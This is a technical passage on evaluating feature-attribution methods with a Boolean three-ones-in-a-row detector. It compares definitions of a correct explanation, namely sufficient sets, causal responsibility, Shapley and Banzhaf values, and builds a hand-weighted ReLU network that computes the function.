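For thresholds below certainty, we also need to know how often a random string contains a block. It is easier to count the strings without a block. Any such string of three or more bits starts with 0, 10 or 110, and the rest can be any string without a block. The count for each length is therefore the sum of the counts for the three lengths before it.

| Length | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
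|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strings without a block | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 13 | 24 | 44 | 81 | 149 |

These are the tribonacci numbers, and the entry *Tribonacci numbers* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) lists them into the billions. Of the 256 strings of eight bits, 149 contain no block and 107 contain at least one. If every bit is a fair coin toss, the output is 1 with probability 107/256, or about 0.42.

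### Input A: a single block

Input A is 01110010, with ones at positions 2, 3, 4 and 7. Fixing positions 2, 3 and 4 guarantees an output of 1 whatever the other five bits are, because those positions form a full window of ones. Any set of fixed positions that guarantees this output must include a full window of ones, since otherwise setting all the free bits to 0 would leave no three ones in a row. A has only one full window, so {2, 3, 4} is its only prime implicant.

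A lower threshold allows smaller sets. *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe* (Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta, 2021) describes the problem as a message between two people. Alice has an input, and Bob has only the classifier. Alice can send Bob a limited number of pixels, and he fills in the rest at random before running the classifier. She should send the pixels that most reliably reproduce the original result. For A, the question is which bits Alice should send if she can send only one or two.

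Suppose she sends positions 2 and 3. Bob can fill the other six positions in 64 ways. The output is 0 only if positions 1 and 4 are both 0 and positions 5 to 8 contain no block. The table above gives 13 ways to fill four positions without a block, so the output stays at 1 in 64 − 13 = 51 cases.

For positions 3 and 4, Bob fails only if positions 2 and 5 are 0 and positions 6 to 8 are not all 1, which leaves 7 possibilities for those three bits. Position 1 can be anything, so there are 2 × 7 = 14 failures and 50 successes. Either pair has a 3/4 chance that an adjacent 1 will complete a block. The pair {2, 3} does slightly better because it leaves four bits in which a separate block could appear, while {3, 4} leaves only three.

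Positions 2 and 4 do worse because the result depends more on the bit between them. If position 3 is 0, position 1 can again be anything, and a failure requires positions 4 to 8 to start with 1 and contain no block. Of the 24 strings of length five without a block, 13 start with 0 and 11 start with 1. That gives 2 × 11 = 22 failures and 42 successes.

With position 3 alone, Bob has 128 fillings, and he fails only if the run through position 3 has length one or two. If the run is just position 3, then positions 2 and 4 are 0, position 1 is free and positions 5 to 8 have 13 possibilities, which gives 26 fillings. The run can also consist of positions 2 and 3 (13 ways) or positions 3 and 4 (14 ways), as before. In total, there are 53 failures and 75 successes.

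| Positions held fixed | Possible fillings | Fillings without a block | Probability of output 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 256 | 149 | 107/256 ≈ 0.42 |
| 3 | 128 | 53 | 75/128 ≈ 0.59 |
| 2, 4 | 64 | 22 | 42/64 ≈ 0.66 |
| 3, 4 | 64 | 14 | 50/64 ≈ 0.78 |
| 2, 3 | 64 | 13 | 51/64 ≈ 0.80 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 32 | 0 | 1 |

No single position gives a higher probability than position 3, and no pair gives a higher one than {2, 3}. Fixing one of A's zeros never raises the probability, because a zero can only prevent blocks. For example, holding position 1 at 0 lowers it from 0.42 to 47/128, or about 0.37. The number of positions needed therefore rises in steps as the threshold δ increases.

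```
positions needed

3 |                                        ==========
2 |                             ===========
1 |                     ========
0 |=====================
  +--------------------------------------------------
   0                  0.42    0.59       0.80       1
                      threshold δ
```

Distortion here is half the probability of a change, so the steps lie at 149/512, 53/256 and 13/128. The smallest set is {3} at δ = 0.55, {2, 3} at δ = 0.79, and the whole block at δ = 0.9.

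Low thresholds also allow answers that include a one outside the block in A. At δ = 0.5 a single position is enough, and four qualify: position 3 with 75 successes out of 128, position 4 with 70, and positions 2 and 7 with 67 each. Position 7 is outside the block, but Bob cannot know that if he receives only one bit. Positions 2 and 7 are mirror images of each other in the string, so a one at either place makes a block somewhere equally likely. Just above the last step, {2, 3, 7} also passes, with a probability of 27/32, or about 0.84. Above that probability, {2, 3, 4} is the only set of three that passes. A tester can therefore set δ somewhat below 1 without changing the correct answer for A, but not as low as 0.8.

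The best sets for A happen to be nested, going from {3} to {2, 3} to {2, 3, 4}, so a relevance map that ranks position 3 first, 2 second and 4 third is optimal at all three sizes. In general, as Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta note, a map optimised for one number of features may do poorly at others. They modify Rate-Distortion Explanation to let the user specify the number of features directly, and one of their variants solves the problem for several sizes and averages the results. Doing this by hand for A at sizes one, two and three gives position 3 a score of 1, position 2 a score of 2/3 and position 4 a score of 1/3. The ranking is right, but the differences in score come from the random filling, since the three positions are equally indispensable when δ = 1.

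### Input B: two equally good answers

Input B is 01111000, which has a run of four ones at positions 2 to 5. Two three-position windows contain only ones, so {2, 3, 4} and {3, 4, 5} both guarantee the output. They are the same size and neither has a superfluous position, so they are equally good explanations. A benchmark that stored only {2, 3, 4} as the answer would wrongly penalise a method for finding {3, 4, 5}.

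The three ones chosen from the run must be consecutive. A map that ranks positions 2, 3 and 5 highest misses position 4, and fixing only those three bits gives an output of 1 for 26 of the 32 possible inputs. Positions 3 and 4 belong to both correct sets, {2, 3, 4} and {3, 4, 5}. Marking all four positions is sufficient but includes one more than necessary.

The tie disappears at some lower thresholds. Among the pairs in B, {2, 3} preserves the output in 51 of 64 cases, {3, 4} in 50 and {4, 5} in 48. At δ = 0.79, {2, 3} is therefore the only smallest set. The left end of the run is favored only because of where the run lies between the ends of the string.

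Ties are common enough that a tester cannot treat them as exceptions. For a positive decision, each window of three ones is a smallest sufficient set, so the number of correct answers equals the number of such windows. OEIS's *Triangle read by rows* counts binary strings by how many windows of three zeros they contain, and the counts are the same for ones.

| Full windows | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
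|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strings of eight bits | 149 | 56 | 29 | 14 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

Of the 107 positive strings, 56 have a unique answer and 51 have two or more. The string of eight ones has six.

Other designed tasks also allow more than one correct way to mark the evidence, even though the tester knows exactly how the network reaches its decision. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) uses hand-set weights for LSTMs, a type of network that reads its input one symbol at a time. One of these networks looks for certain pairs of letters in order, such as an a followed at any distance by a b. The string aacb contains two instances, because either a can be paired with the b.

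### Input D: an explanation made of zeros

Input D is 11011011. It has six ones but no three in a row, so the output is 0. To guarantee this output, a set must include a zero from every window, because any window without a fixed zero could be all ones. The zero at position 3 blocks the windows that start at positions 1, 2 and 3. The zero at position 6 blocks the windows that start at 4, 5 and 6. Together they block all six windows, so {3, 6} is sufficient. It is also the only prime implicant, since D has no other zeros and the guarantee requires both.

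The zeros at positions 3 and 6 explain the output of 0. The six ones do not support it, even though they make up three quarters of the string. If we fix the ones and choose the other two positions by fair coin tosses, the output stays 0 only when both come up 0, which has probability 1/4. When the whole string is random, the probability of output 0 is 149/256, or about 0.58. Fixing only the zero at position 3 raises it to 3/4, and fixing both zeros raises it to 1.

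D is an extreme case because it is the only one of the 28 strings with six ones that has no block. OEIS's *Triangular array T given by T(n,k) = number of 01-words* counts the strings without a block by their number of ones. The pair {3, 6} is the only pair that includes a position from each of the six windows, so it is the unique smallest explanation for the 64 negative strings, out of 149, that have zeros at both positions. These include D and 00000000.

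The remaining negative strings need more. In 01100110, the zeros at positions 1, 4, 5 and 8 are each the only zero in some window, so all four are necessary. Checking the remaining cases shows that only this string needs four and the other 84 need three. Ties occur here as well. For example, 10100101 has two smallest sets, {2, 4, 7} and {2, 5, 7}.

For negative decisions, the distinction between a prime implicant and a smallest set also becomes relevant again. It does not matter for the block detector's positive decisions, because every prime implicant is then a window of three ones. For 00000000, {3, 6}, {2, 4, 7} and {1, 4, 5, 8} are all prime implicants, and the one-by-one procedure might end with any of them, depending on the order. Whether the longer ones count as correct is a matter of definition, which the tester has to settle before scoring.

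*Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (2021) includes another test in which the class depends on the absence of a feature, using synthetic images of simple shapes. Its methods look for the parts that distinguish an image from a counterfactual, an altered version that belongs to a different class. For D, changing either zero to a one creates a block and so gives a counterfactual.

*Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018) labels molecules by an artificial rule that requires some chemical fragments to be present and others to be absent. It scores attributions for the two groups separately and reverses the sign for the fragments that must be absent, since their atoms should count against the positive class. In the block detector, the zeros in D should likewise get negative attributions if the method explains the score for "contains a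 block", but positive ones if it explains the decision "no block".

### Longer strings and longer blocks

A string of d bits has d − k + 1 windows of length k. For the same reason as in A, the smallest explanation of a positive decision consists of k ones, however long the string is.

A negative decision requires at least ⌊d/k⌋ zeros, where the brackets mean rounding down. Cutting the string from the left into non-overlapping windows of k positions gives ⌊d/k⌋ full windows, and each needs its own zero. Zeros at positions k, 2k, 3k and so on achieve this minimum, because any k consecutive positions include a multiple of k. For eight bits and k = 3, these are positions 3 and 6. As 01100110 shows, a string whose zeros lie elsewhere may need more.

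The two kinds of explanation therefore grow differently. With 100 bits and k = 5, a positive explanation has 5 positions, but a negative one has at least 20. Averaging a method's results over both kinds would mix two rather different tasks.

If the ground truth depends on random filling, the tester has to choose the string length and the block size together. According to OEIS, the number of positive strings for k = 3 is 2^d minus a tribonacci number, so the share of strings that contain a block is easy to compute for any length. It is 42% at 8 bits, 70% at 16 bits and 92% at 32 bits. At 32 bits, the correct explanation of every positive decision at δ = 0.9 is the empty set, because a completely random string gives the same output more than 90% of the time. Raising k along with d avoids this, as does setting δ = 1.

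### What the detector tests and what it leaves out

The block detector is appealing mainly because a person can find the ground truth by looking at the string. They look for a run of ones if the decision is positive, and check where zeros interrupt the windows if it is negative.

The correct answer also changes from one input to the next. Position 7 is irrelevant in A but indispensable in 00000111. By contrast, in the artificial dataset that Hooker and colleagues used to test remove-and-retrain, the same 4 of 16 features were always the informative ones. A method that ignored the input and always ranked those four features highest would look perfect on that dataset. On the block detector, any such fixed map fails when the run moves.

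Nor does the number of ones settle the output. The table compares all strings of eight bits with those that contain a block.

| Number of ones | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All strings | 1 | 8 | 28 | 56 | 70 | 56 | 28 | 8 | 1 |
| Strings with a block | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 25 | 40 | 27 | 8 | 1 |

A and B both have four ones, as do 45 strings without a block. Still, a rule that ignored positions and answered 1 for five or more ones would be right on 208 of the 256 strings, or 81%. A network with 81% accuracy might have learned only this rule, and then {2, 3, 4} would not be the correct explanation of its behaviour on any string. *AttributionLab* (2023) avoids this mismatch by designing both the data and the networks, so that the features relevant to the network itself are known. In such a setting the tester can also change one condition at a time,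 and the obvious ones to change for the block detector are d and k.

The evidence for a positive decision is always in neighbouring positions, which makes it easy to see but may unfairly favour methods that smear their scores over adjacent bits. Song and colleagues found a similar advantage for blurred maps in deletion tests on photographs. Negative strings such as D help check for this, because the zeros at positions 3 and 6 have ones on both sides, so smearing would spread relevance to the wrong bits.

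A larger omission concerns how inputs interact. The block detector is monotone, so changing a zero to a one can never turn the output from 1 to 0. Each bit of the block in A therefore helps by itself. Fixing position 3 raises the probability that the output is 1 from 0.42 to 0.59, adding position 2 raises it to 0.80, and adding position 4 raises it to 1. A method that considers bits one at a time can use these increases as a guide at every step.

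The XOR of all eight bits is 1 when the number of ones is odd. If even one bit is free, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so fixing seven bits is no better than fixing none. The staircase therefore has a single step, from zero positions to eight at δ = ½. A method could do well on the block detector but fail completely on this function.

The block detector also has no bit that can cancel the effect of another bit that would otherwise favour a 1. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) tests this kind of conflict with synthetic data in which each continuous feature has a binary partner that cancels its effect when on. The experiments use both trained networks and networks constructed to follow the known rule. One could add such a conflict to the block detector, for example by making the output 0 whenever position 8 is 1, but the simple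 visual check for positives would then no longer be enough.

The detector also has no inputs that matter by different amounts. In a score such as 3x₁ + x₂, changing x₁ by one has three times the effect of changing x₂ by one, and we might expect a good map to reflect that ratio. In A, the ground truth at δ = 1 puts three positions in the set and five outside it, with nothing in between. In one version of Shapley values that Wäldchen and colleagues discuss, the value of a set is how much fixing it raises the expected output, so {2, 3, 4} is worth 1 − 107/256 = 149/256 in A. The Shapley rule then divides such values among the individual positions, whereas a search for a sufficient set only has to find a small group whose combined value is high enough. The block detector can therefore test whether a map ranks the right positions highest, but not whether it gives each of them the right share.

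## When definitions of a correct explanation disagree

Input B, 01111000, has two smallest sufficient sets, {2, 3, 4} and {3, 4, 5}. That much follows from the block detector itself, yet researchers who test attribution methods on Boolean functions would score the four ones in B in several different ways. A simplification shows why. If the four zeros of B stay at 0, the detector reduces to

x₃ AND x₄ AND (x₂ OR x₅),

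because a block must then lie within positions 2 to 5, and any three neighbours from that stretch include both 3 and 4. Positions 3 and 4 are indispensable. Positions 2 and 5 are substitutes, since the output needs only one of them and B has both. Most of the disagreement is about how much credit substitutes deserve.

### One sufficient set or all of them

Schwenke and Atzmueller distinguish two targets, the minimal and the maximal information coverage. The minimal coverage is the collection of all smallest sets of inputs from which one can derive the class. The maximal coverage includes every input that carries information relevant to the class, even if another input makes it redundant. For B, the minimal coverage consists of {2, 3, 4} and {3, 4, 5}, and the maximal coverage is their union, {2, 3, 4, 5}.

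By the minimal standard, a map that marks positions 2, 3 and 4 is complete, and one that marks all four ones has one position too many. The maximal standard requires all four, so the first map misses position 5. Schwenke and Atzmueller criticise an earlier study, whose network computed its function perfectly, for approximating only the maximal coverage and so handling redundant inputs wrongly. They check whether a ranking matches any one of the smallest sets, so a method that ranks 2, 3 and 4 at the top may ignore position 5.

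Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, define a feature as relevant if it belongs to at least one prime implicant and irrelevant otherwise. In B this again makes the four ones relevant and the four zeros irrelevant. The two standards can differ much more on other strings. For 00000000, the smallest sufficient set has only two positions, but every position belongs to some prime implicant, so all eight are relevant.

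### Decisive for the gate

Tritscher, Ring and colleagues (2020) took a different approach in *Evaluation of Post-hoc XAI Approaches Through Synthetic Tabular Data*. They worked through the formula gate by gate, using a definition of relevance in Boolean functions to derive the correct explanations. The data files on the University of Würzburg website contain all 4,096 settings of 12 Boolean features, with a column that lists the relevant features for each row.

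*Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly, 2025) summarises the definition: a feature is relevant if it is decisive for its parent, the gate it feeds. In True AND False, only the False is relevant, because changing it changes the result and changing the True does not.

In True OR True, changing either input alone leaves the result True, so neither is decisive. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues object that both inputs are still important. They compare this case with False OR False, where changing either input changes the result, and maintain that all the inputs in both examples are relevant.

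Positions 2 and 5 of B are a case of True OR True. In the simplified formula, the gate rule marks only positions 3 and 4. This answer has some merit, because these are the only bits of B that change the output when flipped one at a time. But {3, 4} is not sufficient, and a user given this explanation would not learn that the block needs a third one.

The gate rule also depends on how one writes the function. In the original form, an OR over six windows, position 2 feeds the AND for positions 2 to 4, and it is decisive there because all three inputs are 1. Position 1 is decisive for the AND for positions 1 to 3 because it is the only 0, although changing it to 1 could never change the detector's output from 1 to 0. Applied literally, the rule now marks positions 1 to 6. The problem comes from variables that feed several gates, so it does not arise in a function such as (x₁ XOR x₂) AND (x₃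 XOR x₄), where each variable feeds only one.

### Degrees of responsibility

Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues replace the yes-or-no rule with a graded one from the theory of actual causality, the study of what it means for one particular event to cause another. A bit is a cause of the output if there is a set of other bits, called a witness, such that changing all or part of the witness leaves the output unchanged, but changing the whole witness and the bit together changes the output. If the smallest witness has k members, the bit's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1). A bit with no witness has responsibility 0.

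For B, flipping position 3 alone gives 01011000, which has no block, so the witness is empty, k is 0 and the responsibility is 1. The same is true of position 4. Flipping position 2 alone gives 00111000, which still has a block, but if position 5 is already 0, flipping position 2 destroys the last block. Position 5 is therefore a witness of size one, and position 2 has responsibility 1/2. By symmetry, so does position 5. The zeros have no witness, because turning a zero into a one can only create blocks.

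For a read-once formula, in which each variable occurs only once, a computer can find these numbers without searching through witnesses. The algorithm of Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues makes two passes over the formula, and its running time grows linearly with the formula's length.

The first pass goes from the inputs up and records how many bits must change to flip each gate. Each input has a count of 1. The gate x₂ OR x₅ has two true inputs, and both must change, so its count is 1 + 1 = 2. The gate x₃ AND x₄ flips when either input does, so its count is 1. The AND that joins these two gates also flips when either one does, so its count is the smaller of the two, which is 1.

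The second pass works down from the output, counting the bits in the witness so far, starting at 0. At a gate where either input can cause the flip, the count stays the same for both branches. Positions 3 and 4 therefore end with a count of 0 and a responsibility of 1. At a gate where both inputs must change, the count for each branch increases by the number of bits that must change to flip the other input. At x₂ OR x₅, that number is 1 for each input, so positions 2 and 5 each end with a count of 1 and a responsibility of 1/2.

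The algorithm applies here only because the simplified formula uses each variable once. But in the full detector, position 3 occurs in three windows. For formulas that repeat variables, computing exact responsibility is intractable in general. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues instead go through the whole truth table, which is feasible only for small formulas.

For True OR True, the degrees are 1/2 and 1/2, and for False OR False they are 1 and 1. These values separate substitutes from indispensable inputs while giving both some credit. But the 1/2 is a convention. Nothing in the detector determines that a bit with one substitute should get half as much credit as a bit with none, and the Shapley rule gives it much less.

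### Shapley values on the same string

The Shapley value calculation for B starts from a string of zeros, switches the bits to their values in B one at a time, and averages each bit's effect on the output over all orders. The zeros of B never change the output, so only the order of the four ones matters. In each order, the output goes from 0 to 1 exactly once, when the first block is complete.

Position 2 completes the first block only if positions 3 and 4 have come before it and position 5 has not. This happens in two of the 24 possible orders (3, 4, 2, 5 and 4, 3, 2, 5), so position 2 has a Shapley value of 2/24, or 1/12. Position 5 also gets 1/12. In the remaining 20 orders, position 3 or 4 completes the block. These two positions play the same role, so each gets 10/24, or 5/12. The four values add up to 1.

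An indispensable bit therefore gets five times as much as a substitute, compared with twice as much under causal responsibility. The Banzhaf index, another measure of voting power, counts the sets of other bits for which adding the bit changes the output. If we ignore the zeros, each 1 in B has eight sets to check. Adding position 3 changes the output for three of them and adding position 2 changes it for one, a ratio of three to one.

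Unlike the sufficient sets, the values also do not show whether the output requires both position 2 and position 5 or would stay the same without one of them. *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a model that scores film reviews using a few written rules. It returns 0.9 for a text that contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. For a review with both "good" and "nice", it returns 0.7. The minimal sufficient set is just "nice", but the Shapley values are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good", because "good" would have brought the score to 0.6 on its own.

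With a review that contains "nice" and "very good", the two approaches even rank the words differently. The minimal sufficient set is "very" and "good". The Shapley values are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.116 for "very", so "nice", which is outside the sufficient set, gets about three times as much as "very", which is inside it. Camburu and colleagues regard both as correct explanations of different things. The sufficient set concerns this prediction in isolation, whereas the Shapley values average over a neighbourhood of partial reviews. They also criticise studies that compare the two kinds of method on synthetic data without mentioning that their targets differ. In the studies they cite, the two targets coincided on the chosen data, so the comparisons were not wrong, but readers could easily conclude that there is only one correct answer.

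### Can exact Shapley values mislead?

Huang and Marques-Silva take a stronger position. While comparing the SHAP software with exact Shapley values on small circuits, they noticed that the exact values disagreed with logical relevance. Bits that belonged to no prime implicant had nonzero scores, and bits that belonged to one sometimes had a score of zero. Because these values were exact, a better approximation could not remove the disagreement.

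The clearest example comes from *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023), which follows SHAP's definition and draws the features not yet revealed uniformly at random. The function has four input bits and returns 1 if exactly two of the first three bits are 1 and the fourth bit is also 1. For the input 1111 the output is 0, because all of the first three bits are 1. Fixing those three bits guarantees the 0, and no smaller set does. The only prime implicant is {1, 2, 3}, so the fourth bit is irrelevant.

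Its Shapley value depends on how many of the first three bits are already known when its turn comes:

| Known bits among the first three | Expected output before x₄ is known | Expected output after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a random order, the four cases are equally likely, so the fourth bit gets the average, 11/64, or about 0.17. All four values must add up to the actual output minus the expected output of a random string, which is 0 − 3/16. That leaves −23/64 for the other three bits, or about −0.12 each. The fourth bit therefore has the largest score in absolute value, even though it is irrelevant. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that functions with this property exist for any number of inputs of four or more.

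Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, measured how common such failures are by checking all 65,534 non-constant functions of four bits, each with 16 inputs. They mainly report the share of functions with at least one affected input. The share of individual decisions affected, which follows from their counts, is much lower.

| Failure | Functions affected | Decisions affected |
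|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant bit has a score other than 0 | 99.7% | 75% |
| An irrelevant bit outranks a relevant one in absolute value | 61.7% | 10% |
| The same, and both scores have the same sign | 11.6% | 1.1% |
| A relevant bit has a score of 0 | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant bit has the largest absolute score | 1.9% | 0.2% |

The failure in the second row also occurs on B. With random filling instead of zeros, the exact Shapley values are:

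| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | −0.053 | 0.078 | 0.313 | 0.294 | 0.086 | −0.091 | −0.034 | −0.011 |

Position 6 ranks above positions 2 and 5 in absolute value, even though they each belong to a prime implicant and it belongs to none. This is because a one at position 6 could have completed a block with positions 4 and 5. Learning that position 6 is 0 lowers the chance of a block while position 3 is unknown, but makes no difference once positions 2, 3 and 4 are known.

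Ranking the scores with their signs removes the problem on B, since all four ones are positive and all four zeros are negative. The sign also separates the bits in the four-bit example, where the fourth bit counts towards a 1 and the other three towards the actual output of 0. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this defence, arguing that the sign cannot excuse the score because an irrelevant bit plays no part in securing or changing the decision. The defence works in most of the cases, but by their count the irrelevant bit still outranks a relevant one with the same sign in 1.1% of decisions.

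Another objection is that Shapley values and logical relevance may measure different things, so that neither refutes the other. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), a follow-up report, replies that a measure that can give zero to a crucial feature will mislead people however its scores are interpreted. It adds that advocates of Shapley values had promised more, such as equal scores for features with identical influence.

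The objection seems stronger than this reply allows. If some of the first three bits are unknown, the fourth bit does matter in the example, because a 0 there would settle the output. The value 0.17 is correct as a measure of how much, on average, learning the fourth bit raises the expected output, but it is a poor guide to which bits guarantee the 0. Huang and Marques-Silva have shown that a person who uses exact SHAP scores to find the inputs that guarantee an output can look at the wrong ones, even on very simple functions. Calling the scores wrong requires the further premise that an attribution method ought to identify those inputs rather than measure average effects.

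### Repairs to the SHAP score

The same group later proposed a repair that keeps the Shapley rule. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, attribute the failures to the characteristic function, which assigns each set of features the value that the Shapley rule then divides among them. *The Explanation Game* (2025) also attributes the failures solely to the choice of this function and takes its replacement from voting theory. A set of features wins if it is sufficient for the decision and loses otherwise, as a coalition does in a vote. *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024) similarly derives scores from several other voting indices, including Banzhaf's.

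Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) review this work in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* and give a small example. A model with two binary inputs returns 1 whenever x₁ is 1. If x₁ is 0, it returns 3/2 when x₂ is 1 and −1/2 when x₂ is 0. At (1, 1), x₁ alone guarantees the output, so x₂ is irrelevant. The usual Shapley value averages the change in expected output from fixing an input over both possible orders. Fixing x₁ first raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1, while fixing it second lowers the expected output from 5/4 to 1. These changes average to 0, so x₁ gets a score of 0, while x₂ gets 1/4. If the winning coalitions are instead the sets of inputs that guarantee the output when fixed, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0.

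In the four-bit example, the winning coalitions are the sets that contain {1, 2, 3}, so the first three bits get 1/3 each and the fourth gets 0. For B, a set wins if it contains {2, 3, 4} or {3, 4, 5}. This is the same game as the one in which absent bits are 0, because 0 is the worst value a free bit can take when the decision is "contains a block". The repaired scores are therefore 1/12, 5/12, 5/12, 1/12 again.

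The definitions disagree on negative decisions. Input D, 11011011, has output 0, and so does every string made from it by setting bits to zero. With a baseline of zeros, all eight Shapley values are therefore 0. If the sufficient sets are the winning coalitions, the zeros at positions 3 and 6 get 1/2 each. A benchmark that used Shapley values with a baseline of zeros as its ground truth would thus have no explanation for negative decisions, which are half of its task.

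The repair requires more computation. Huang and Marques-Silva had already argued that any variant of the Shapley value that respects relevance is unlikely to have a polynomial-time algorithm, even for d-DNNF circuits, on which the original version is tractable. This is not an obstacle for functions of a few bits. Létoffé and colleagues also propose a small change to the SHAP software that removes some of the failures and barely affects its speed.

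It also removes information that some users want. Adding a feature to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient, so no feature can have a negative score, and a feature that counted against the decision looks the same as an irrelevant one. Camburu and colleagues describe a beer review with an amazing appearance, a good smell and a bad taste, which a model scores 1, 0.6 and −0.6. The total is 1, the maximum. The words "amazing" and "appearance" are sufficient, so the smallest explanation leaves out the smell and the taste, which cancelled out. Ordinary Shapley values include those words but do not make the cancellation clear either. The word "smell" gets 0.15 and "taste" gets 0.03, although the model treats the two aspects alike.

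### What a benchmark has to declare

Here are the candidate answers for B side by side. In the first two rows, 1 means that the position belongs to the explanation.

| Definition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In at least one smallest sufficient set | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Changes the output when flipped alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
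| Causal responsibility | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value, absent bits 0 | 0 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Banzhaf index, absent bits 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value, absent bits random | −0.053 | 0.078 | 0.313 | 0.294 | 0.086 | −0.091 | −0.034 | −0.011 |

A tester has to say whether the correct explanation is a set of inputs or a division of credit among them. If it is a set, the tester must also say whether finding one of several equally small sets is enough.

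A definition must be equally precise about how it treats absent inputs. The two Shapley rows use the same rule, function and string, and differ only in what replaces a missing bit. A method that reproduced one row perfectly would be wrong when judged by the other. Logical sufficiency instead requires the output to stay the same under every possible replacement. Some researchers require a statistical association between an input and the output, but this would exclude none of the eight positions, since each is associated with the output over random strings.

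How much the choice of definition matters depends on what the tester compares. Responsibility, the Shapley value with absent bits at 0 and the Banzhaf index all rank the positions of B in the same order, with 3 and 4 tied at the top, then 2 and 5, then the rest. A test can distinguish these three definitions on B only if it compares the sizes of the scores. With random filling, the order depends on whether the tester keeps the signs or takes absolute values. If the tester keeps the signs, the order for a negative decision, as with D, also depends on which of the two outputs the method explains.

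*Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to voting indices for explaining models, recommends asking what would change under a different index. It treats a change in the top-ranked feature as a reason to find out what each index measures, not necessarily as a reason to distrust them. In its example, the effect of removing one feature should determine the sign of that feature's score. Only the counterfactual index guarantees this, because it considers that removal alone, while Shapley and Banzhaf also average over all the other combinations.

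A benchmark can also favour a method by sharing its definition of a correct explanation. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues score every method against causal responsibility, and their own tool, B-ReX, which is designed to estimate it, scores best. SHAP and integrated gradients divide a change in the output among the inputs, so part of their distance from the ground truth may come from this difference in definition and would remain even if their calculations were exact. For B, an exact Shapley calculation with a baseline of zeros would lose marks because it gives position 2 a fifth of what it gives position 3, while responsibility gives it half. To call this an error, the tester would have to show that the method's users want responsibility.

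Some maps are wrong by every definition in the table. A map that ranks position 8 above position 3 is wrong whether the target is a set, a share of the credit or the effect of a single flip, and whether absent bits are set to zero or drawn uniformly at random. Such errors are the strongest evidence that a Boolean benchmark can produce against a method, because they do not depend on which of these definitions the tester chooses.

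## Making a network compute the chosen function

Attribution methods explain networks, so after choosing a Boolean function and defining a correct explanation, a tester needs a network that computes the function. The tester can write the weights by hand or train the network on examples. With hand-written weights, the tester knows exactly how the network reaches its answer, but trained networks are the kind that people want to explain.

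### A block detector in two steps

The three bits of a window add up to 3 if all of them are 1, and to at most 2 otherwise. Subtracting 2 and applying ReLU therefore gives 1 for a full window and 0 for any other. The network needs one such unit for each of the six windows:

hᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ + xᵢ₊₁ + xᵢ₊₂ − 2), for i = 1 to 6

The sum of these units can exceed 1, because a long run of ones fills several windows. The output step caps it:

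y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (h₁ + h₂ + … + h₆))

The table shows the calculation for inputs A (01110010) and D (11011011).

| Window | 1–3 | 2–4 | 3–5 | 4–6 | 5–7 | 6–8 | Sum of hᵢ | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: number of ones | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | | |
| A: hᵢ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 − ReLU(0) = 1 |
| D: number of ones | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | | |
| D: hᵢ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 − ReLU(1) = 0 |

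The cap matters for a string such as 01111110, which we call C. It has four full windows, so the sum is 4 and the output is 1 − ReLU(−3) = 1.

The same reasoning applies to all 256 strings, and it works for any length d and block size k if each of the d − k + 1 units subtracts k − 1 instead of 2. We can therefore be as certain that a hand-built detector is correct for 100 bits as for eight, although nobody could run it on all 2¹⁰⁰ strings.

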